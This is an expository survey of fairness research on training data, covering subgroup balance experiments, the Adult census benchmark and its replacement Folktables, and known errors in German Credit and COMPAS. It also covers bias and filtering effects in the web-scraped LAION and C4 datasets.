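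Changing the mix of ages in the training data did not remove the age gap. The youngest patients got the most accurate results under all three mixes, even when most of the images came from older people. That training set was smaller than the balanced one (2,348 images against 4,120), so the two are not directly comparable. But the youngest patients also did best when every age band was equally represented, so the gap has some cause other than unequal representation.

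### Where balance was not enough

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had already questioned whether counting people is the right approach. They studied models that recognise objects in COCO, a large photograph collection, and actions in another called imSitu. They removed images until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women.

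Their measure needs some explanation. They trained a second program to guess whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from the first model's predictions alone, such as "plate, table, knife". They then had a program make the same guess from the true labels, after adding random mistakes until the labels were only as accurate as the model. The difference is the bias that the model has added:

Amplification = (gender guessed correctly from predictions) − (gender guessed correctly from equally accurate labels)

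In COCO, the first figure was 70.5% and the second 60.5%, an amplification of 9.9 points before rounding. After balancing, the figures were 63.2% and 52.9%, an amplification of 10.4 points. Balancing made gender harder to guess overall but did not reduce the amplification. In imSitu, amplification rose from 20.5 to 21.6 points after balancing.

A model trained on gender-balanced data can still be biased, probably because people can only balance a dataset on attributes they have labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but unlabelled children are often in the background of cooking scenes and appear more often with women. A model can learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking, and will then report cooking too often for women.

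This experiment has two weaknesses. Balancing COCO discarded nearly three-quarters of its images, so the amount of data changed along with the mix. Amplification also measures only how far the model's predictions follow gender, not whether it makes more mistakes about women.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained face recognition models on 89 racial mixes, always with 5,000 people and 18 photographs of each. They then tested whether the models could tell if two photographs showed the same person. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each of the dataset's four racial categories, for selected mixes. The last column gives the variance between the four scores, which is zero when the model is equally accurate for all groups.

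| Training mix | African | Asian | White | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quarters | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, rest equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| 60% African, rest equal | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 9.5 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

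The balanced set was neither the most accurate nor the fairest. A set with 60% African faces did at least as well for every group and four points better for African faces. Starting from a mix with 40% Indian faces, giving 5% of the places to African faces cut the variance from 11.3 to 6.9, but giving them another 5% raised it to 10.8. No sensible theory predicts this fall and rise, so small differences in the table may be chance. The finding that a set split equally among the four groups left accuracy nine points higher for white faces than for African and Asian faces is much more reliable than any estimate of the ideal mix.

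Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, instead kept the data fixed and varied the model. They used gender-balanced subsets of two collections of celebrity faces, CelebA and VGGFace2, and trained 29 neural network designs under different settings, for a total of 355 runs. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model placed closer to it than another picture of the same person, then took the difference between the averages for men and women.

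That difference varied widely between designs, and choosing the most accurate model did not reliably give the fairest one. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. An automated search for better designs produced a model for CelebA with an error rate of 3.2% and a disparity of 1.96, compared with 11.3% and 4.6 for ArcFace, a standard method. The gain on VGGFace2 was slight.

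Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the models' designs. A safer conclusion is that design affects how strongly a model responds to differences in the data, because a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still contain photographs that differ between the two groups.

### The 2025 experiments on when the mix matters

By 2025 the results conflicted, and two groups of researchers tried to explain why. Ceccon and colleagues tested seven datasets and found that wrong labels did more harm than missing people. To test the effect of missing people, they removed the disadvantaged group without replacing it. Removing all the women from the chest X-rays that Larrazabal and colleagues had used widened the gap between women and men, which is consistent with the earlier paper. But removing unmarried people from the census data narrowed the gap in true positive rates between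 them and married people from 0.36 to 0.29.

In the photographs of skin conditions, wrong labels widened the gap much more than missing patients did. Removing every patient with very dark skin widened it from 0.09 to 0.11, a change small enough to be due to chance. Keeping those patients but mislabelling a fifth of their positive cases widened it to 0.16, and mislabelling all of their positive cases widened it to 0.28. In the census data, wrong labels widened the gap less and less as the researchers weakened the proxies for gender by deleting the features most closely linked to it, one at a time.

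In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on chest X-rays, skin lesion images and online comments. For each type of data, they trained a model on a random sample, then trained it further on one of 11 sets of equal size. One group's share rose from 0 to 100% across the sets, in steps of ten percentage points. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the data into groups, such as by sex, age or type of image.

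The effect of changing a group's share of the second round of training data ranged from none to large. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether the second round included only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the second round included none from that source. These results are weaker evidence of what happens when a group is missing from training entirely, because the first round had included every group.

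None of the usual explanations reliably predicted which groups would gain. Patients with support devices, for instance, made up less than 20% of the first sample, but increasing their share in the second round did not help them. Groups that started with poor accuracy often gained nothing.

Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how far apart the model places the groups internally. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, Z, before it gives an answer. Let Y be the true answer and A the group. Suppose that for any set S of possible values of Z, and for both sick and healthy patients,

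|P(Z in S | Y, A = 1) − P(Z in S | Y, A = 0)| ≤ ε

If ε is small, the model represents sick men much like sick women, and healthy men much like healthy women. The model's last step labels some set of these representations "sick", so its true positive rates for men and women can differ by at most ε, whatever mix of people is in the data used to train that step. The proof covers only retraining of this last step. In the experiments, groups that the model represented more differently tended to be more sensitive to the mix, but the evidence that one causes the other is preliminary.

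If the idea holds up, a developer could first measure the separation between groups and pay for more data only where it is likely to help. The idea would also explain some of the disagreement between papers. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUCs from 0.64 to 0.99 for models identifying people's groups in eleven medical tests.

### The data bias profile

Ceccon and colleagues designed their data bias profile to warn developers of such problems before they build anything. It combines the measures of representation and label bias described earlier with a score for how well the rest of the record predicts group membership. The label measure also compares how reliably a trained model ranks each group's positive cases above the other group's negative ones.

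To test the profile, the researchers damaged each dataset in one way at a time and checked which measures changed. In nearly all cases, only the measure meant to detect that kind of damage did. The exception was the reoffending data, where the label measure hardly rose as they corrupted more labels.

They also tried using the profile to choose a remedy. It showed strong proxies for marital status in the census data and weak proxies for ethnicity in a set of employment records. As expected from the profile, deleting the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness in the census data but barely changed it in the employment records.

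The profile handles two groups at a time and has no threshold for how much bias is too much. If a disease is harder to detect in men, a model will separate sick from healthy patients less well among men than among women, even when every label is right, and the profile will probably wrongly record this as label bias.

### Why equal numbers give unequal results

That example is realistic. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* describes a model trained on equal numbers of women and men. Raumanns and colleagues cite the model as evidence that anatomy alone can produce a performance gap. Training on more men might help such a model, but equal numbers did not make the task equally hard for both sexes.

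Photographs can also differ in quality or framing. In the face data that Gwilliam and colleagues used, Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training images than in the test images, while the framing of African and white faces was more similar across the two sets. This may be why models trained only on Asian faces scored lower on Asian faces (71.8%) than models trained only on white faces did (76.4%). Adding more Asian faces of the same kind might not have helped.

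Accurate labels matter even for a group that supplies most of the data. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue in X-rays from three makes of scanner. Hologic machines supplied 89% of the images and Fujifilm machines 2.7%. For one make at a time, the researchers took 30% of patients in the second-highest of four density grades and relabelled their images as "not dense".

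When they did this to Fujifilm, the model found 75% of dense cases on Fujifilm images, down from 92%, and results on other scanners' images were hardly worse. When they did it to Hologic, the model still found 90% of dense cases on Hologic images if they set its threshold using correctly labelled data, but only 52% if that data had the same faulty labels. These groups were scanners, and nobody has yet shown that groups of people behave the same way, but the result supports the advice to use scarce, careful labelling for testing.

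A dataset can also have equal numbers of men and women but more disease among the men. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* examines this with a type of scan that combines light and ultrasound. Its four training sets ranged from one with equal disease rates in both sexes to one in which every sick person was male. A model trained on the last set can score well by recognising men, and will then miss sick women.

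Finally, groups overlap. A dataset of 40 Black men, 10 Black women, 10 white men and 40 white women has equal numbers of men and women and of Black and white people, but only one person in ten is a Black woman. Balancing every combination of race, sex and age solves this in theory, but leaves very few people in each combination. Ferrara shows that standard audits often report unfairness in such small groups that is only noise, and proposes that auditors state the smallest disparity they could detect at each group size.

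### Alternatives to a better mix

Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people of each race and ten photographs of each person. They then enlarged the data for one race by adding either five more photographs of each person or ten photographs each of 1,250 new people. Both methods added the same number of photographs, but more photographs of the same people raised accuracy further in all but one comparison. When the added photographs were of white people already in the dataset, accuracy improved nearly as much on African faces as on white ones.

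Reweighting, which makes errors on a small group count for more during training, requires even fewer resources. In the invented hiring example with 900 people from one group and 100 from another, counting each of the 100 nine times would have the same effect on the best cut-off as equal numbers. But this adds no new information, and any wrong labels among the 100 would also count nine times. Raumanns and colleagues cite an experiment by Stanley and others (2024) in which reweighting effectively reduced biases deliberately added to brain scans. Alloula and colleagues report that some papers found large improvements and others found none.

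Synthetic examples are new images made by a generator that has learned from real ones. Ktena and others (2024), cited by Raumanns and colleagues, found that synthetic images improved fairness for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. A generator can only vary what it has learned, so it probably helps least with people who are almost absent from the real data.

Changing the model can reduce bias more than any of these methods in some settings. Wang and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a second program predicts gender from the model's internal numbers and training penalises the model when the prediction is right. The next table compares this with balancing and with blacking out the people in each picture. Accuracy is an F1 score, which falls when the model misses things or reports things that aren't there.

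| Method | COCO: amplification | COCO: accuracy | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, ordinary model | 9.9 | 53.8 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Balanced data | 10.4 | 42.9 | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| People blacked out | 5.3 | 41.8 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Adversarial training | 4.6 | 52.5 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Balanced data and adversarial training | 2.5 | 39.0 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Later results are less encouraging when one group is very small. Raumanns and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed the gap between the sexes in balanced and mostly female data but did little in mostly male data. *FairSplit* (2026) reports a harder test on celebrity photographs, with one group cut to 5% of the training set. An ordinary model's rates of positive answers for the two groups differed by 54.0 percentage points. Adversarial training reduced this gap only to 52.3. A new method, which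 divides up the model's internal numbers, reduced it to 18.2, while average precision (a measure of accuracy) fell from 84.1 to 80.7.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that hiding demographic information from a model can create new bias. In the hiring example, a model that couldn't tell the groups apart had to misjudge some applicants.

### Gaps that close because people do worse

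A disparity can also shrink because the better-served group gets worse results, which philosophers and fairness researchers call levelling down. This happened with the most equal of the 89 face recognition mixes, which contained 25% African and 75% Asian faces. The four groups' scores were within two points of each other, but all were lower than with the balanced set. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 72.1% for white faces, from 75.3% to 70.4% for Indian faces, and slightly for African and Asian faces.

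Some developers have deliberately corrupted the training labels of the group for which a model is more accurate. Dooley and colleagues applied this technique to eight combinations of model and dataset, and error rose in all eight. In the best case, the disparity fell from 2.18 to 0.03, while the error rate rose from 3.3% to 5.2%. In five of the eight, the disparity also grew.

Whether levelling down is ever acceptable depends on the use. Fewer correct matches for white people might be acceptable if a police force would otherwise misuse the tool against everyone else, but a hospital gains nothing by missing more cancers in men. A rule based only on the gap between groups ignores this difference. If the rule allowed a gap of at most five points between the best- and worst-served groups, the face recognition model that was worse for everyone would pass. The model trained on 60% African faces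 would fail, although it was at least as good for every group as the model trained on the balanced set.

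## The Adult census dataset as a shared benchmark for fairness research

Researchers testing bias-reduction methods on tabular data have most often used a dataset called Adult. It is the nearest thing fairness research has to a single common dataset, although nobody planned for it to become one.

*Adult* (1996), a dataset in the free online UCI Machine Learning Repository, contains 48,842 records with 14 features each, such as age, education, occupation, race and sex. Each record describes a working person over 16. Barry Becker extracted the records from 1994 US census data. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Becker and Ronny Kohavi intended Adult for comparing learning algorithms in general.

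*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the Adult dataset's use in fairness research to a 2009 paper that used it partly because it records attributes such as sex and race. A much-cited 2013 paper tested a method called learning fair representations on Adult, and that method became a standard baseline. Popular fairness software packages then included Adult as an example. By 2021, more than 300 fairness papers had used the dataset.

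### Where the $50,000 line falls

The median American income in 1994 was $26,000, so $50,000 was a high threshold, especially for groups with lower pay. Ding and colleagues calculated what share of each group earned less than $50,000, and how often a standard model trained on Adult was right.

| Group | Earned less than $50,000 | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
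| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

The model seems to work best for Black people and women, although models often do worse for disadvantaged groups. Its accuracy is high for these groups because the correct answer for nearly everyone in them is "no". A program that answered "no" for every woman would be right about 89% of the time. The model was about four percentage points more accurate than always answering "no" for women, compared with nine for the whole population.

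High accuracy also masked a serious racial disparity. A stronger model that Ding and colleagues trained on a reconstruction of Adult correctly identified 58.0% of the white people who earned more than $50,000, but only 46.5% of the Black people who did.

### How the results changed with the line, the state and the year

To try other income thresholds, Ding and colleagues needed people's actual incomes, which Adult leaves out. Its documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database". The researchers identified the survey it came from, matched Adult's columns one at a time against more than 400 candidate variables, and rebuilt a slightly larger version with 49,531 records.

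"Retiring Adult" tested three ways of making a model fairer at income thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. The first, learning fair representations, changes the data before training. The second adds a fairness constraint during training, and the third sets a different cut-off for each group afterwards. The aim was demographic parity, which means giving the favourable answer to the same share of each group.

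Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more with the income threshold near $25,000 than with it near $50,000. Papers that used Adult have therefore probably understated how much accuracy would be lost by enforcing fairness at a more typical threshold. The conflict between measures of fairness also depended on the threshold. When the second method enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, so few people earned enough that the researchers could not meaningfully compare the methods on that gap.

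The effects of fairness methods also varied by state. In newer census data, learning fair representations reduced the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Setting separate cut-offs lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity in the state where it was trained could fail to do so in another.

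In the national data, an ordinary model predicted a high income for white people more often than for Black people, by 17.7 percentage points. Learning fair representations, the famous method, reduced this gap only to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 78.7%. Separate cut-offs reduced the gap to 0.3 points with an accuracy of 79.2%, though they treat two people with the same score differently, as in the hiring example.

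Time had less effect. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate on data from each later year up to 2018, but their demographic parity gaps hardly changed.

Ding and colleagues also compared 1994 with 2018 and found that the gap in true positive rates between white and Black people had grown from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points, even though the newer data had about 30 times as many records. They conclude that bigger and newer datasets do not necessarily reduce disparities. The comparison is imperfect, because about 37% of people in the newer data earned more than $50,000, against 24% in 1994, and their own experiments show that changing this income threshold changes the results.

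Their more general argument doesn't depend on that comparison. With enough good photographs, a face recognition system can in principle bring its errors close to zero for everyone. But nobody can predict a person's income perfectly from a few facts about them, so some errors will remain and developers have to decide who bears them.

### Folktables

Ding and colleagues built a replacement called Folktables, a free software package that turns census records into prediction tasks. It draws on the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The table shows the five original tasks with national data from 2018. Its last two columns compare the results of always giving the most common answer with those of a strong model.

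| What the model predicts | Whom the task covers | Records | Commonest answer | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Being in work | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
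| Commute over 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Each task came in 255 versions, one for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. Researchers can also define their own tasks and choose a different income threshold. The default stayed at $50,000 so that Folktables could replace Adult, which is convenient but preserves an arbitrary choice. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) instead uses the median, about $38,000.

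Folktables is much easier to update than Adult because the package fetches records from the Census Bureau, which releases a new survey every year. The bureau pays to collect the data and checks its quality. *Retiring Adult* commits its four authors to maintaining the software, listing errors, labelling each version and reviewing changes that other people suggest. This division of labour is sensible, but only the bureau has a budget and a legal duty to do its part.

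The law requires Americans to answer the survey. That makes the sample more representative than a group of volunteers, but the people in it never agreed to take part and, unlike Sony's participants, can't withdraw. The data also cover only the United States.

### Use of Adult since 2021

Researchers have adopted Folktables but still use Adult. The newest count is in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), whose search was last updated in September 2025. Of 95 studies of fairness in software, 48 used Adult, 37 used German Credit and 30 used COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records. Folktables is not on the paper's list of nine common datasets.

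An earlier survey, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), found Adult in 249 of 324 papers with experiments (77%). The two surveys covered different kinds of paper, so the drop from 77% to 51% is not good evidence that use of Adult has declined.

Papers from 2026 differ in whether and how they use Adult. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses Folktables instead, while *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* uses 120 tasks from the American Community Survey and adds Adult and German Credit. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* found few real datasets for a task with three possible answers, so it created one by sorting the people in Adult by income and education.

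### Errors in German Credit and COMPAS

German Credit describes 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict who repaid on time. The key to its codes was badly wrong. It reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German.

Another mistake did more damage to fairness research. One column combines sex with marital status and uses the same code for men who were single and women who were married, separated or divorced, so researchers cannot recover a borrower's sex. The UCI Machine Learning Repository published a corrected version, *South German Credit*, in 2019 and warns on that dataset's page of "severe errors" in the original.

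Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 22 papers that used German Credit and found that 10 reported extracting the borrower's sex. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, note that some other researchers kept doing so after the correction came out. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) still uses sex as the protected attribute, more than six years after the correction. At least one of the two groups labelled by sex contains both men and women, so a smaller gap between the groups is weak evidence of less sex discrimination.

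The correction had little chance of reaching everyone, because it appeared as a new dataset with a new name and people who already had the old files had no reason to look for it. Adult has a similar problem, since its UCI page has no warning about the income threshold. Nobody is responsible for telling users about faults, which also helps explain why researchers keep using datasets after their creators withdraw them.

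The COMPAS data have been just as popular as the Adult dataset and are harder to correct. COMPAS is a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica gathered records of people the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, to investigate it for racial bias, and researchers then adopted the records as a general test for fairness methods. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The data therefore contained too many reoffenders, and researchers had mostly used the files unchanged.

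Researchers can fix a cut-off, but *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes faults in the COMPAS data that better processing can't remove. The label records whether police arrested someone again, so it has the bias typical of arrest records. A model with equal true positive rates for Black and white defendants on this data predicts arrests equally well for both groups, but may still predict crime less well for one of them. Researchers can't check this because there is no independent record of who committed crimes.

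Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic example and to try well-designed simulations instead. They still support research on criminal justice data, but want researchers to work with specialists who know how courts use risk scores. One of them had reviewed several papers that treated a prediction of high risk as the desirable outcome simply because the dataset labels it "positive".

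### Different versions under one name

A common dataset allows a fair comparison only if everyone uses it in the same way. Two of the 2026 papers already mentioned give different sizes for Adult, which has 48,842 people in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* and 47,621 in *Where to Intervene?*.

Simson, Fabris and Kern used Bank Marketing, a popular dataset about selling savings products by telephone, to measure how much such choices matter. Nine papers had prepared it in seven different ways, for instance by choosing different protected attributes or age cutoffs. The researchers trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by performance and by fairness. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement between versions averaged 0.75 for performance but only 0.04 for fairness, so the fairest model on one version could be among the least fair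 on another.

Readers often can't tell which version of the dataset a paper used. Simson and colleagues found that in half of 262 experiments, they either could not establish which features the model received or had to guess. A shared dataset therefore works poorly as a standard unless researchers also share rules for preparing it.

These choices also affect which groups are studied. Of 59 papers that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, 53 reduced its six categories to two, either by deleting people's records or by merging them into a group such as "Other". Only one kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. None of the 36 datasets in the study recorded religion, so a researcher who relied on them could not have tested for discrimination against Muslims.

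Researchers can also tune a method to Adult more easily than to a withheld government test, because Adult's answers are public. Even without tuning, a useless method can appear to work by chance. If 300 teams each tested such a method and accepted a result that chance would produce one time in 20, about 15 would seem to have succeeded.

### The case for common data

If one method narrows a gap by five points on loan records and another by three points on exam results, nobody can say which is better. Researchers can compare the methods by testing both on the same records. A common dataset also means that one careful study of it, like *Retiring Adult*, can help researchers interpret hundreds of earlier papers. Fabris and colleagues add that using a familiar dataset shows that researchers did not make up the data to suit their method.

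The need to compare results can lead researchers to keep using a dataset they know is bad. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms of COMPAS but still uses the dataset because the method the paper improves on was tested on it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes Adult, COMPAS and German Credit for a similar reason, and adds Folktables tasks because of the problems with those three datasets. Bao and colleagues call leaving out a familiar dataset a "dangerous gamble" because reviewers may reject the paper for it. Conferences could reduce this pressure by telling reviewers not to ask for these datasets.

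A larger shared collection of datasets keeps most of the benefit of a single benchmark. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with notes on each and common software for preparing them. The team tested seven fairness methods and an ordinary model on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, five times each, giving 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and many of the attempts changed the scores by 0.01 or less. Outperforming other methods on Adult alone is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other datasets.

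The results depended partly on how well the rest of a record predicted the protected attribute. Such proxies also mattered in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. FairGround can help developers find datasets that resemble their own in this respect. It also offers smaller selections of datasets for people who can't test on all of them.

FairGround still has gaps, since nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States. To respect licences, it downloads each dataset from the original source instead of keeping its own public copy. Its maintainers can correct how their software reads a file, but they rely on the original publisher to keep the file available and fix mistakes in it.

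## Web-scraped training sets: LAION and filtered text

FairGround leaves each of its datasets with the original publisher. LAION, a German non-profit that makes datasets for AI research, similarly leaves billions of pictures on the websites that host them. LAION (2023) explains that its datasets contain only links to content on the public web, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from those websites.

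Developers use web-scraped collections to train models that generate images or text. These models need far more examples than a model that predicts income. An image model learns from pictures paired with captions, and a language model learns from text alone. The web has an enormous supply of both, and nobody has to write labels for them.

LAION-5B, the largest of LAION's sets, has 5.85 billion pairs of image and caption, too many to check by hand. A person checking one pair a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 800 years. Asking everyone in the pictures for consent, as Sony did for its own dataset, would take even longer. LAION therefore uses software to select the pairs, and the selection affects who appears in the data and how they appear.

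### How LAION chose its images

LAION released its first large set, of 400 million image-text pairs, in 2021. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a community effort to give the public a dataset big enough to train such models. To build the larger set described in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), LAION searched Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008, for images with alt-text. Browsers show this text when they can't display a picture, and screen readers read it aloud to blind users. Many website owners write it to attract search engines, so it often describes the image poorly.

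After discarding tiny images and very short captions, the team had about 50 billion pairs. It then used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to test whether each caption fitted its picture. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers, u, and a caption into another, v, and scores how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90% of all pairs. It tagged offensive images instead of deleting them, so that users could decide for themselves and researchers could study the problem. Three companies sponsored the work, including Stability AI, which helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion.

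Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research, and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models' biases. But developers trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it, and that model reached tens of millions of users, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024).

### The people in LAION-400M

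LAION's files don't record the gender or race of the people pictured. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) adds labels for both across the whole of the smaller set. A detection program drew boxes around people, and the researchers kept the 200 million boxes that were large enough to judge. Three AI models then labelled a sample by apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity. The researchers trained a classifier mainly on the cases where all three agreed, and used it to label the rest.

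The gender labels are fairly reliable, with 97% accuracy on held-out examples. The race labels are much less reliable. Two people labelled 648 of the images, and their agreement was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.65 with each other and averaged 0.64 with the classifier. The classifier therefore did about as well as a person, but only because people often disagree about a stranger's race. The labels also describe appearance, not how people identify.

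About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. Roughly 28% showed White people, four times the share showing Black people, the next largest group. In more than half of the boxes, race was unclear.

The researchers then looked for captions containing any of 63 words related to crime and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in the group's share when the caption has a crime word |
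|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these pictures as in the dataset overall. Of their captions that were not neutral, 40% were negative, the highest share of any group. The figure was 33% for men and 21% for women.

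A crime word in a caption doesn't mean that the person pictured is a criminal. The picture may show a victim, a lawyer or a police officer, and the method can't distinguish between them. But a model trained on the same captions may not distinguish between them either, and could learn to associate certain kinds of faces with crime words.

The racial comparisons have a further problem. To find examples for the race classifier, the researchers searched captions for countries and other terms linked to each group, so some of the associations they found later, such as cricket with South Asian men, may partly reflect that search. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge this for cultural topics, but it could also affect the crime figures if the classifier learned to treat soldiers or weapons as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern.

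### How much of the bias reaches the models

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether these patterns in the data predict bias in models. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept the pictures showing only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

They then measured the same tilt in models. For versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, they checked whether the model placed each word closer to pictures of women or of men. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures of each kind of person and counted the women. A straight line fitted to the results explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias from word to word, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's.

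This is strong evidence that the data matter, since the prediction uses only counts of who appears with which word. But it doesn't mean that the data cause 60–70% of the bias and the model causes the rest, because a model can amplify bias even when the data predict its output perfectly. Suppose women appear in 40%, 45% and 70% of the pictures for three jobs, and a generator draws women 30%, 40% and 90% of the time. The generator has doubled each job's distance from an even split, but a straight line still fits the figures exactly, so the data would "explain" 100% of the bias.

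The study is also a comparison rather than an experiment, since nobody retrained the models on a corrected version of LAION-400M to see whether the bias fell. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

To remove these associations, a developer would have to balance the pictures for each word, not just include equal numbers of men and women overall. That raises a separate political dispute over whether an image generator should depict the world as it is or as it ought to be.

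### Whether larger sets contain more hate

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger datasets dilute bad data, as some developers have hoped. They ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the roughly 2.3 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B. The detector flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344% of the LAION-5B captions.

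The paper's headline increase of nearly 12% compares the most cautious estimates for the two sets. The plain increase is 15%, or about five more captions in every 10,000. The difference is too consistent to be chance. In the larger set, 0.344% amounts to about eight million captions.

Something other than size may have caused the increase in hateful content. LAION lowered the minimum CLIP score for an image-text pair from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two releases, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that this looser filter, or a worse sample of web pages, could explain the increase. Two datasets are too few to establish a general rule about scale, but they show that enlarging this one did not reduce its proportion of hateful content.

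The detector's scores are also open to argument. It gave a hate score of 0.90 out of 1 to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Readers would disagree about whether that is hateful or ordinary politics, so anyone who used the detector to clean a dataset would be taking a side.

LAION's own tags did not solve the problem, because its safety classifier checked only the images. The researchers found captions about sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive images. They recommend checking both images and captions, and publishing the scores so that each user can set a limit. Someone making illustrations for children might reasonably want a stricter limit than a stock photo company.

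### Filters that remove minorities

Stricter filtering can discriminate too. The best-known example is C4, a collection of English text that Google researchers made from one month of Common Crawl and used to train the language model T5. They deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting them.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of the deleted pages, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics.

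The researchers used a model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. When the researchers read 50 deleted pages that contained "lesbian" or "gay", they found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of those discussed same-sex marriage.

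Dropping the blocklist would have helped less than these figures suggest. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished C4, and the deletion rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist. Other factors explain most of the shortage. The web may contain little of this dialect, an earlier filter that kept only text rated at least 99% likely to be English may have removed some, and the model used to identify the dialect was trained on tweets and may not recognise it on ordinary web pages.

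Image filters have a similar effect without using a word list. Hong and colleagues examined CommonPool, a collection of web images and captions that researchers use to compare filtering methods. They applied the standard filter, which keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, to a version with 12.8 million pairs. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions that mentioned other identities.

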